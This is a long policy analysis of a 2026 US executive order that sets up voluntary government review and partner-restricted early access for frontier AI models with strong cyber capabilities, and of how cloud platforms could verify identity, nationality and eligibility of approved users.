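Officials argued for weeks over how strict and how compulsory the scheme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Leaked accounts of a draft in May suggested that the government might demand new frontier models 90 days before public launch, according to ITPro's *Trump wants AI models 90 days before they go public*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that Trump called off a first signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. The version he signed allows up to 30 days before launch.

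The government was already testing models by agreement with developers. In early May, the Commerce Department, which houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Trump's order also gave officials a role in deciding who else could use a model before its public release.

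Section 3 of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several departments 60 days to build the system. The text has three clauses.

Under clause (a), officials must develop a classified way of measuring a model's cyber capabilities and set the threshold above which it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it after consulting other officials, who share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". Since the clause mentions only cyber capabilities, a model that was dangerous solely because of its skill in biology would seem to fall outside it.

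Clause (b) calls for a voluntary framework under which a developer can do three things:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property
- work with the government to select the "trusted partners" that will get early access

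The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe them as coming before release. A developer that planned to give partners access on 1 October and the public access on 1 November could give officials access from 1 September. The order does not limit how long the stage with partners may last.

It also sets no criteria for choosing partners, only the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure. The nearest thing to guidance is in section 2, where Trump tells the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get suitable tools, including covered models where appropriate. Such organisations had mostly missed out on Project Glasswing.

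Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for releasing AI models, but the clause does not ban licensing. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, so Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's use of export law against Anthropic did not contradict the order's text. Section 5 also creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer that thought officials had made the scheme compulsory could not sue on the basis of the order alone.

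### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Anthropic's two models were still offline when OpenAI became the first company to accept limits before a release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on 24 June that GPT-5.6 would go to a small group of partners at the government's request, according to The Information. In a memo the next day, he wrote that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" during the preview.

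The request came from the White House's cyber and science policy offices, according to one unnamed source quoted by Axios. The source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

The preview began on 26 June. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the government asked for it but describes a weaker role for the government than Altman's memo did. OpenAI wrote that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government", which could mean anything from notifying the government to giving it a veto. OpenAI also said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders.

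There were about 20 approved partners, and Amazon Bedrock was one way to access OpenAI's model, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz (2026). It is not clear whether AWS checked customers against the approved list or simply opened the accounts that OpenAI named.

OpenAI rated GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, below the "Critical" level of hacking ability on its own risk scale. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, the model found bugs and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. The government asked for restrictions anyway, so a company's published risk scale is a poor guide to when officials will step in.

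The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the model, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Altman later said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, according to Fortune (2026), but did not give details. GPT-5.6 became available to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

### Reports of government control, and the denial

An unnamed source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light" for the public release. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted", according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026).

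On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported a broader claim from two unnamed people, who said the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models. The White House had launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, the same week. One person said Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving which companies got new models, and one said future releases to partners would need explicit government approval. The order provides for a clearinghouse to coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches, but gives it no role in choosing users.

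A White House official told CNBC that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". That may be true legally, but it is hard to accept as a description of events, since OpenAI had publicly said that it limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and Trump's order provides for officials to help select partners.

The evidence for a permanent system of approvals is much weaker. It consists of predictions by unnamed people, which companies' disclosures since July do not confirm. OpenAI and Google kept using their own programmes to decide who got new models first. Officials may have approved the names privately, but neither company has said so.

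### The unpublished framework

On 3 August, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been ready by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three unnamed sources who said the White House did not plan to publish it.

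Nobody outside the process can check what the framework contains. Unnamed people briefed on the meetings gave these details to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026):

- A covered model is closed, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks, but there is no clear definition of "state-of-the-art" or of the risks.
- During the government's 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it.
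- Officials from several agencies carry out the review, preferably on a version close to the one the public will get.
- Nothing in the framework restricts open models after their release.

The access logs and limits on employees would protect a model during the review, but it was unclear whether a hospital or any foreign government could become a trusted partner.

Critics on opposite sides of the debate over AI regulation objected to the secrecy. According to Fortune (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules on advanced AI, argued that a rulebook does not work if only tech companies know what is in it. Semafor reported that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected a "de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything from the Biden administration.

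Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event later that month to promote the framework. No text had appeared by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still did not know, including which models the framework covered and who had access to it. There is no sign that the White House has published the framework since.

### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

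Altman confirmed that the government had reviewed GPT-6 Astra, a much stronger model that OpenAI released on 3 September. He told Axios that the process was voluntary, adding, "But we of course did it" (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the government had not asked for any changes.

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at its Critical level. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The overview covers Astra's safeguards at length but does not mention the government's review. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI first gave Astra to organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned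 to offer it to paying ChatGPT customers within days. The versions for both groups blocked the most advanced hacking abilities.

On 30 September, Google gave Gemini 4 Argon only to vetted cybersecurity experts and said it was voluntarily giving the US government early access, according to Arab News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns*. Six companies had signed a voluntary White House accord on safety policies and audits the day before.

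| Model | First outside users | Government's part, as the company described it | Plan for wider release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | About 20 partners | Asked for the limited preview and learned who the partners were | Within weeks (it took 13 days) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Organisations in Daybreak Access | Reviewed the model and asked for no changes | Within days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Vetted cybersecurity experts | Received early access | After feedback from testers |

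Astra was more dangerous than GPT-5.6 by OpenAI's own measure, yet the government seems to have restricted it less. The reason could be better safeguards, a longer review before release, or greater trust in OpenAI among officials. Without a published standard, outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

### Five tests for a fair process

The day after companies saw the framework, a consultant on AI governance proposed a way to judge it. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that governments may reasonably review such models before release, as they have reviewed other technologies with military uses for decades. De Mooy's concern is whether officials follow rules that others can read or use their own discretion. De Mooy lists five things that a developer, a business customer or a member of Congress should be able to find out.

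De Mooy thinks a developer should be able to predict whether a model will be covered before it finishes training it. The test details can stay secret, but the kinds of capability that trigger a review and the standard of evidence should be public. Developers now know that cyber capabilities matter and that the NSA director decides. They can ask about a particular model, which helps companies already in contact with officials, but they cannot work out the answer themselves.

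A public threshold for computing power would be easier to apply. The earlier federal threshold was 10^26 operations, and the European Union uses 10^25. De Mooy would use such a number only to screen models, because better algorithms and inexpensive extra training can make a model more dangerous without putting it above the threshold.

A fair review process would have a maximum length, after which the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power and gave their reasons. The order's 30-day period partly meets this standard, but the public rules do not specify when the period starts, whether officials can extend it, or what happens when it ends. GPT-5.6's period with partners was short, at 13 days, but the order did not require it to be.

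De Mooy considers the question of who gets access, and by what criteria, the least examined part of the process and possibly the most important. Officials have not published criteria for choosing the 20 or so GPT-5.6 partners or the roughly 100 organisations they exempted from the Anthropic order. An approved company can repair its systems sooner and build products on a better model than its competitors have. De Mooy calls the result industrial policy without accountability, and expects researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups to lose out because they lack the standing to negotiate.

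**How to challenge a decision.** De Mooy wants developers to receive written reasons, a specified way to get any restriction lifted and an appeal to a different authority. The order provides none of these. The White House's position is that officials never grant permission, which would leave no refusal to appeal against. OpenAI dealt with the government's concerns by sending staff to Washington and changing its product, which a hospital that wanted GPT-5.6 in June could not have done.

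Under the present arrangement, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or even disclose that it took place. People know about Astra's review because Altman and Brockman chose to talk about it. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to stop publishing its assessments of models. De Mooy calls for at least annual figures on the number, length and outcomes of reviews, a summary for Congress, and prompt notice of any restriction.

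### The case for secrecy and speed

The White House has said little to defend the secrecy. It did not respond when Semafor asked for its reasons, and an official told Axios only that materials being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

There are better arguments for keeping the framework private. If a developer knew the exact tests, it could train a model to score just below the threshold. Foreign intelligence services could learn from the tests which attacks worry American officials most. A public list of partners would show thieves where to look for powerful tools with fewer safeguards. Officials can also change a private framework quickly as models improve. OpenAI and the government dealt with GPT-5.6 in a few weeks, whereas the Commerce Department took three years to propose a rule under the 2021 order on cloud customers.

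These are good reasons to hide the test questions and perhaps the partners' names, but not the time limit, the criteria for choosing partners or the number of reviews. De Mooy points out that export rules have long included public thresholds, such as the strength of encryption or the speed of a chip, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. As for speed, letting developers release a model if the government hasn't objected by a deadline would give them more certainty than an open-ended negotiation.

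Secrecy can also make the scheme less effective. Semafor reported industry concerns that companies that officials have not briefed may decide against a review because they know too little about it. Stan (2026) notes in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies are the ones that have read the rules, and that a coalition of groups from the left and right has asked for their publication. The disadvantage to smaller developers may be slight while only a few companies can build a covered model. It would matter more to a small company whose next model unexpectedly crossed the threshold, since its larger rivals helped to shape the rules.

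### How voluntary the scheme is

No law that the administration has cited requires a developer to submit a model for review. De Mooy doubts that the government could force one to do so without invoking the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry. But the government has used export controls against a company that turned down a request. It imposed them after asking Anthropic for 24 hours to withdraw Fable 5, according to administration officials quoted anonymously in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026). Insurance Journal (2026) concluded that the administration was creating the licensing regime that Trump had disclaimed earlier that month.

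OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 less than two weeks after that order, while the order was still in force. OpenAI may well have feared similar treatment, but there are other possible explanations. It had been working with officials on the release since before Anthropic's shutdown, according to Axios' source. A review also has commercial value, because a company can tell nervous customers that the government has examined its model. Quartz (2026) reported Altman's argument that developers of powerful models need to be confident in their safety claims, "because otherwise the world is going to get uncomfortable very fast". Anthropic had also restricted Mythos Preview in April without any known government request.

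Under the executive order, officials had no approval to withhold, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) dismisses Brockman's reassurance for that reason. But Lutnick could have sent OpenAI an export order like the one he sent Anthropic, so the lack of any request for changes during Astra's review does carry some information.

No leading developer is publicly known to have declined a review, released its model and suffered no consequences, which would be the clearest evidence that the scheme is voluntary. If the government responded with an export order, the developer might well win in court, because the legal basis for applying such an order to ordinary prompts is weak, but it could lose weeks of business first. Calling the scheme "voluntary" is therefore accurate about developers' legal duties but misleading about their practical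 position. The scheme is not voluntary for customers outside the chosen group, who have no say in whether they wait.

### Kimi K3 and the limits of acting alone

Limits on American models may achieve little if people can get similar abilities elsewhere. By late June, this objection had divided Trump's allies. David Sacks, who had defended the order against Anthropic earlier that month, now warned that the country would depart from its "pro-innovation" strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

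Sacks soon had a better argument. On 17 July, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which had largely caught up with Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 and beat American models on at least one independent benchmark, according to CNBC. Counting from the start of GPT-5.6's preview, OpenAI had a 21-day lead over Moonshot, but it served only approved partners for the first 13 days, before releasing the model to the public. Those 13 days are about as long as maintainers took, on average, to fix one severe flaw that Project Glasswing had found.

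Part of the objection is that an approved-user list for an American model protects nobody if hackers can find the same flaws with a Chinese one. Anthropic's tests in June support this for the flaws in Amazon's report, which an earlier Kimi model also found. But neither those tests nor general benchmarks show that rivals match the strongest American models at hacking. Less than seven weeks after Moonshot unveiled K3, OpenAI released Astra, which had crossed a threshold for hacking ability that GPT-5.6 had not. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are Chinese and remain some months behind the strongest American models. Limiting access to the strongest models can therefore still give defenders more time, provided they use it and the limit ends when rivals catch up.

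Another part of the objection is that customers may turn to other suppliers. Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) reports that Martin Chorzempa, who studies export controls, argues that they always encourage alternative suppliers. The article adds that other countries are looking to mine their own rare earths after China cut off access to its supply. The research firm Gartner described the Anthropic order as the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, and expected it to happen again. A foreign bank concerned about this might keep a Chinese model ready as a backup. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, thinks such models will be attractive for some applications, especially when customers can run them themselves.

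Leicht nevertheless doubts that competition will restrain the administration, because no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). This argument is fairly strong for customers, since serving a whole country's banks and hospitals takes a great many chips, but weaker for attackers, who may need only a few answers and can rent the hardware. The loss of customers also depends on the kind of restriction, because a business can plan for a new model arriving two weeks late much more easily than for suddenly losing one it already uses.

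If the reported definition is right, the framework does not cover open models. American developers could then avoid a review by publishing their weights, which gives them an incentive to choose the one kind of release that nobody can reverse. Officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Including them would close the gap for American developers that chose to take part, but Moonshot would have little reason to join.

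## How a cloud platform could check and admit approved users

To apply a nationality rule without a shutdown like the one in June 2026, a platform would need to check its customers beforehand and record the results on their accounts. OpenAI already runs most of this process for its Daybreak Access programme (formerly Trusted Access for Cyber), but without the nationality check.

### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

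OpenAI announced its first such check for business customers in April 2025. An organisation that wanted certain future models had to submit one person's government ID, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days, according to Gülen's *OpenAI wants your ID before you access its future APIs* (2025). Under OpenAI's current rules (*API Organization Verification*), a person can verify only one account or organisation. This makes it harder for dealers to hoard accounts and resell access, a trade described in *AI巨头收紧身份验证* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu.

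Anthropic began asking some Claude users for an ID and a live selfie in mid-April 2026, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude*. A new privacy policy followed on 8 July. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* limits the change to consumer accounts, so it does not affect business plans or the developer platform.

It is less clear how often Anthropic asks users to verify their identity. According to SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026), a spokesperson said the checks were for a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and gave them a way to appeal. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* also mentions routine checks and access to "certain capabilities", and describes a separate check for businesses.

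Huxiu presents export controls as one of the pressures behind these checks. But the June order cannot have prompted Anthropic's new policy, because Anthropic emailed users about it on 10 June, two days before the order. The checks also would not have been enough to comply with the order, because both companies accept driving licences.

### Checking an organisation and its owners

Suppose the hospital from the earlier example applies for Daybreak. It fills in a form, and the contractor Persona then emails the hospital's contact to verify the business, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*. The hospital may have to supply its legal name, address and tax or registration number, and show that the applicant is authorised to act for it. OpenAI or its contractor may compare these details with official records. OpenAI then decides whether the hospital is eligible and suitable.

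Registration records can show that a company exists without showing who controls it. American companies are currently exempt from a federal requirement to report their owners, according to PolicyRisk, a website on US policy. A cloud platform would therefore have to ask the company who controls it or pay for its own research.

Agents who set up companies are not a dependable source either. In an older experiment, the political scientist Daniel Nielson and colleagues contacted such agents around the world under 21 aliases. Brigham Young University's news service, BYU News, reported that nearly half did not ask for the identity documents the law required. These problems matter little for a well-known hospital, but they do matter for a new security consultancy owned by a foreign holding company.

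### Proving who a person is

A photo ID and a live selfie connect a face to a document at the time of the check, but they do not protect the account afterwards. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* distinguishes proving an identity once from confirming at each login that the same person has returned.

For the second job, OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have a hardware security key, a small device that holds a login secret nobody can copy. Existing users had until 1 October 2026 to get one. Applicants must set up the key before OpenAI will check their ID. Organisations follow separate rules, which can include a central sign-in system that the customer runs.

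### Establishing nationality

A cloud platform can verify a user's name and face without learning their nationality. It could easily confuse four facts about a user, each of which needs different evidence.

| Fact | Evidence a platform could use | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Location when sending a request | Internet address | Software can disguise it, and people travel |
| Country of residence | Residence permit, US green card | A temporary permit does not make someone a permanent resident |
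| Citizenship | Passport, naturalisation certificate | The person may have another citizenship |
| Employer | Confirmation from the employer, company sign-in | The person may be a contractor or also work elsewhere |

The June order applied to "foreign persons", a term that does not cover US citizens, permanent residents, or people with refugee status or asylum. An American passport or a green card would therefore normally be enough to show that a user is not a foreign person. A German passport would not be enough to show that a user is one, because its holder might also have a green card.

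Most export licences are for particular countries, which makes the question harder. According to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) generally goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, so an Indian citizen who becomes a permanent resident of the United Kingdom counts as British, even while visiting Germany or the United States. A platform that checked only the person's Indian passport would get this wrong, so it would also have to ask about later changes and rely on the user to be honest. In uncertain cases, BIS looks at family, professional, financial and employment ties, which no automated form could weigh.

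A user's nationality also depends on which law applies. The arms export rules count every country where a person holds or has held citizenship, or holds permanent residence, according to Boston College's *Key Definitions*. An Iranian who moved to Canada and became a citizen could count as Canadian under the ordinary export rules, but as both Iranian and Canadian under the arms rules. The Commerce Department's inspector general once recommended using country of birth for the ordinary rules, but BIS refused, according to an article on Mondaq.

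A user's employer can matter as much as their nationality. BIS gives the example of an Indian citizen on sabbatical from an organisation on the Entity List. An American company needs a licence to share technology with this person, even if the technology is not otherwise controlled for India, because BIS treats sharing it with them as a transfer to their employer.

A cloud platform could leave the nationality check to employers, as the government did when it exempted about 100 organisations in June, but employers may not know every employee's nationality. New employees in the United States must prove that they are allowed to work there, but the documents they use often do not reveal their citizenship or immigration status, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024).

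An employer may ask for proof of status in a separate check, but the department advises limiting this to people whose jobs involve controlled items. The employer generally may not reserve those jobs for US citizens. General Motors settled for $365,000 in April 2023, according to Reed Smith, and had to stop requiring permanent residents to show foreign passports as a condition of employment, according to National Law Review. These rules apply to employers, not to a cloud company checking its customers. But a hospital told to keep foreigners from using a model could break them by giving the work only to citizens.

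### Turning approval into a permission

To enforce an approval, a platform must attach it to something it can recognise in a request. OpenAI approves an organisation's account number and specific API keys and user IDs, so a hospital's approval doesn't extend to everyone with a hospital email address.

Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator turns it on for chosen staff or for one project, a separate part of the account with its own keys. With some newer models, each request must also specify Daybreak access, or the normal safeguards apply. The hospital can therefore leave the safeguards on when the engineer uses the same model to write a letter.

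OpenAI grants access in levels:

- Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. It reduces refusals on some general models, but not on the strongest ones.
- Daybreak Red is for advanced work such as developing exploits and testing a system by attacking it. It needs separate approval and is normally open only to organisations.
- GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised security model, needs another approval on top of Red. By default, customers can reach it through the API only from internet addresses on an approved list.

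Customers can also use Daybreak through Amazon Bedrock by contacting their AWS account team, but they still need OpenAI's approval. A platform that ran the whole process would have to add checks on identity, ownership and nationality. The last stage, controlling access, would be more familiar, because cloud platforms already let administrators decide which employees and programs can use a particular service.

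### Rechecking and revoking access

Eligibility can change after approval. An employee may leave, a foreign company may buy the customer, or a foreign engineer may get a green card and become eligible. OpenAI requires organisations to report important changes to the information in their applications, and to report suspected misuse of their credentials immediately. Because this relies on customers to report honestly, a platform could also give each permission an expiry date and repeat the checks before renewing it, or check again when the company's registration changes.

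OpenAI rechecks some facts itself. According to its troubleshooting page, it can withdraw an individual's access if they turn off the required account security or no longer have a suitable hardware key. Fixing the problem does not automatically restore access. The person must verify their identity again and reapply, and approval is not guaranteed.

OpenAI can also suspend or end an organisation's access at its sole discretion, without a refund. Its support staff cannot overrule a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. In one case, OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individuals affected and apologised, but still required them to reapply under the current requirements. A company can treat customers this way when it is offering an optional extra. If the government required the same check for access to any frontier model, users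 would need the same written reasons and outside appeal that De Mooy wants for developers.

### Three ways to decide who qualifies

A platform could follow these steps whether or not it decides who deserves access. The government could send it a list of approved users, the platform could judge applicants itself, or an independent body could issue a credential that every platform accepts.

| | Government list | Platform's own decision | Independent credential |
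|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the standard | Officials | Ideally the government, in published criteria | The independent body, under public rules |
| What the platform does | Matches accounts to names | Investigates each applicant | Confirms that the credential is valid and belongs to the user |
| Suitable number of users | Hundreds of organisations | Thousands or more | Potentially millions |
| Where to appeal | The department that made the list | The platform, unless the law provides for another body | The independent body |

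The government came closest to the first design in June, with its list of about 100 organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. Officials can draw on secret intelligence when they choose whom to list, and they can produce a list quickly in an emergency. The platform also has a clear defence if it admits someone on the list. However, it still has to find the right accounts, and a hospital group may have dozens under different names. Officials are also likely to leave out organisations they have never heard of, and someone has to keep the list up to date.

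Daybreak is similar to the second design, except that the developer, OpenAI, decides whom to admit. It considers identity, risk, intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Two honest reviewers could easily disagree about that last criterion. Published criteria would need to be more specific, for example by requiring a registered business, a named security manager and proof of permission to test each system. Even then, AWS might accept a consultancy that Google rejected. A cloud company also earns money from the customers it admits, but might face penalties for admitting the wrong ones.

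An independent credential would spare customers from repeating the process on every platform. Banking offers a partial precedent. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has described "know-your-customer utilities", central stores of customer information that banks can consult. Some people in the industry told GAO that using them for money-transfer companies and charities could lower costs. But each bank still makes its own decision about the customer, while an AI credential would also record that the customer had been approved.

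The credential could also limit what the platform learns. When Persona checks a ChatGPT user's age, it tells OpenAI only that the person is an adult, according to Huxiu. The body issuing the credential could similarly confirm to AWS that someone is eligible without sending their passport. It would still hold the documents itself, and it would have to tell every platform promptly when it withdrew a credential. It would also need a rule on who pays for its mistakes, or cautious platforms would repeat the checks.

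The list is the most practical design for a few organisations that immediately need a model with fewer safeguards. For thousands of ordinary security teams, a credential from an independent body seems better, because the body approving users would not also be selling them access. Until such a body exists, published criteria with an outside appeal would be a reasonable substitute.

### What a 2% error rate would mean

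Any of these designs will make mistakes, and even a small error rate affects many people when the check applies to everyone. Suppose a platform has 10 million users, of whom 1% are ineligible, and its check is right 98% of the time for both groups. It would wrongly reject 198,000 eligible users and admit 2,000 ineligible ones.

| | Admitted | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible users | 9,702,000 | 198,000 | 9,900,000 |
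| Ineligible users | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

The check blocks 98% of ineligible users and 2% of eligible ones. Because eligible users outnumber ineligible ones by 99 to 1, about two-thirds of the people it blocks are eligible.

Appeals would correct some mistakes, but the platform could not tell in advance which appeals were justified. If all 296,000 blocked users appealed and each case took 20 minutes, the platform would need about 50 full-time staff for a year. A check that was right 99.9% of the time would reduce the number of wrongly blocked users to 9,900.

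The figure of 2,000 wrongly admitted users may also be too low, because impostors can try again. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success and all 100,000 ineligible users tried five times, about 9,600 of them (9.6%) would get in. OpenAI's limit of one account or organisation per person helps to prevent this, although stolen or forged documents would weaken it.

Suppose the platform vets 100 organisations by hand and spends 40 hours on each. Two people could do the work in a year. With the same proportions, the platform would wrongly reject about two eligible organisations and have about a 2% chance of admitting an ineligible one. The rejected organisations could phone someone and send more documents.

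However, vetting an organisation does not vet its staff. If the 100 organisations had 5,000 employees each, the platform would have approved the employers of 500,000 people without checking any of the employees. It could limit the risk by having each organisation name 20 users and then checking those 2,000 people. Wrongly admitting one user would also matter more than in the first example if approved users got a model with fewer safeguards.

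### Resellers and downstream users

Even a perfect check of the hospital's staff would miss people who reach the model through the hospital's products. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warned in June that a nationality rule could apply well beyond people who log in directly. The firm's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to look for every internal tool, sales platform and automated system that could send requests to a restricted model, including tools that automatically switch to the newest model.

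OpenAI avoids the problem in Daybreak by banning customers from reselling access, passing on outsiders' requests or building Daybreak into a product for other people. The hospital could use Daybreak to test its patient chatbot but not to run the chatbot.

The ban would be hard on organisations that pay someone else to protect their computers. A small clinic without a security team may depend entirely on an outside provider. OpenAI therefore has a separate partner programme for work that serves outside customers, and in August 2026 it opened advanced models to approved security providers, as Ticong (2026) reported in *OpenAI Gives Approved Security Providers Access to Advanced Daybreak Cyber Models*.

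For general models, a ban would shut down many legitimate products. A platform could instead require resellers and toolmakers to check their own users and attach the result to each request. The platform would then depend on those companies' honesty, so it would need to test a sample of the checks and be able to block one downstream user without cutting off the rest.

### Shared accounts, stolen credentials and software agents

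OpenAI makes the customer responsible for everything done with its approved credentials, including an API key that several engineers share. If someone misuses the credentials in breach of the terms and a third party claims damages, the customer must generally pay, with no limit on its liability. This liability gives a customer such as a hospital a strong reason to control the key, but it does not show which engineer used the key. Individual sign-ins would show this, unless the hospital's staff reach the model through a shared program.

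Hardware keys protect people's logins against stolen passwords and fake login pages. They do less to protect an API key that a program uses without anyone present. Accepting requests only from approved internet addresses helps, because a thief who copies the API key cannot use it from any other address. But a thief who has taken over a computer inside an approved hospital can send requests from the hospital's address.

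Software agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, make it harder to say who the user is. Suppose an approved engineer sets up an agent to review every change to the hospital's code. When a contractor in Canada submits a change, the agent sends it to the model and gives the contractor the answer. The request reaches the platform with an approved project and key, but the person who benefits is a foreigner whom nobody has checked.

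A sensible rule would assign each agent to a responsible person and give it narrower permissions than that person has. The hospital's software would also have to check who can trigger the agent and who receives its answers, since the platform usually cannot see either. OpenAI lets approved services as well as people use a Daybreak project, but it requires the work to be internal, so the hospital has to decide whether the contractor counts as part of its authorised team.

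### Cato's case against broad checks

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts identity checks for a small group that gets early access to the strongest models, but it opposes a broader duty to identify and monitor AI customers. It argues that such a duty makes sense only if several assumptions are all true, including that officials can define the risky activity, that milder measures are not enough, and that the information collected will lead to useful enforcement.

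Cato doubts that anyone can clearly define risky cybersecurity work, and expects a developer facing penalties to report every borderline case. It would first try tougher penalties for hackers, more funding for investigators and stronger security at the organisations hackers attack.

Cato also does not expect questions about users to distinguish a hospital's security tester from a ransomware gang member who types the same prompt, because the criminal would lie. This is a good objection to the Bedrock form, on which customers describe themselves. It is weaker if the platform checks the answers against outside records or asks the hospital to confirm that it employs the tester. A determined criminal could still steal an identity, spread the work across several accounts or run an open-weight model on private hardware.

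Cato's privacy objection is harder to answer. A thief who stole records of what thousands of companies are testing could see where those companies are weak. Researchers and journalists might stop asking legitimate questions if they thought the government could read their prompts. A platform can reduce these risks by storing identity records separately from prompts and deleting both quickly, but investigators will want to link the two and keep them longer.

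Collecting identity documents also creates risks. Under its new policy, Anthropic may collect a template of a user's facial geometry, which, unlike a password, the user cannot change if it is stolen. Some users have criticised Persona's retention practices and its links to Peter Thiel, an investor in both Persona and Anthropic. GAO has also warned about the concentration of sensitive identity data at such contractors, according to ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona*. Anthropic says it does not copy or store the images, does not train models on them and collects only what it needs. These promises limit Anthropic's use of the data, but they would not stop a thief who broke into Persona from misusing it.

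### What identity checks achieve in banking

Cato's main evidence comes from banking. It estimates that the American reporting rules cost $59 billion in one year. Banks filed 28 million reports that year, which led to only 275 investigations by the tax authority, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

The last figure understates the benefits because it covers one agency and only the investigations that began with a report. In a survey of six federal law enforcement agencies, described in GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), more than 72% of personnel said they had used banks' reports to investigate crimes since 2015. The survey is good evidence that investigators use the reports, but it does not show how many of those cases would have failed without them, or whether the benefits justify the cost.

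There is better evidence on whether banks treat risky customers differently. In an experiment reported in *Banking bad?*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) set up a dozen shell companies and sent more than 15,000 emails asking 5,000 banks around the world for accounts. They varied the apparent risk at random, so that some companies looked innocent while others suggested corruption, tax evasion or terrorist financing.

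In an early summary, Nielson (2021) called the banks "remarkably insensitive to risk". According to a summary by PoliSciData, the version published in 2025 found that banks did respond to the risk associated with a company's country, but the effects were small. The experiment tested banks' replies to emails, so some banks that replied might have refused the company later. Even so, it suggests that a cloud platform could follow a checklist faithfully and still treat a suspicious applicant much like an ordinary one.

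The criminologist Peter Reuter, who co-led a study of the worldwide effort against money laundering, called the effort's results "somewhere between disappointing and wretched", according to Maryland Today. Some banks overreached, and others ignored dubious transactions.

The cost of checking each customer is easier to estimate. Banks in a GAO study spent $5 to $44 on due diligence for each new account, with an average of $15, according to Banking Exchange's *The Cost of AML Compliance for US Banks*. At that average, checking the 10 million users in the earlier example would cost about $150 million, and the full range would be $50 million to $440 million. A large cloud company could afford that. The estimate leaves out later monitoring and reports, and due diligence made up only 29% of the banks' compliance costs.

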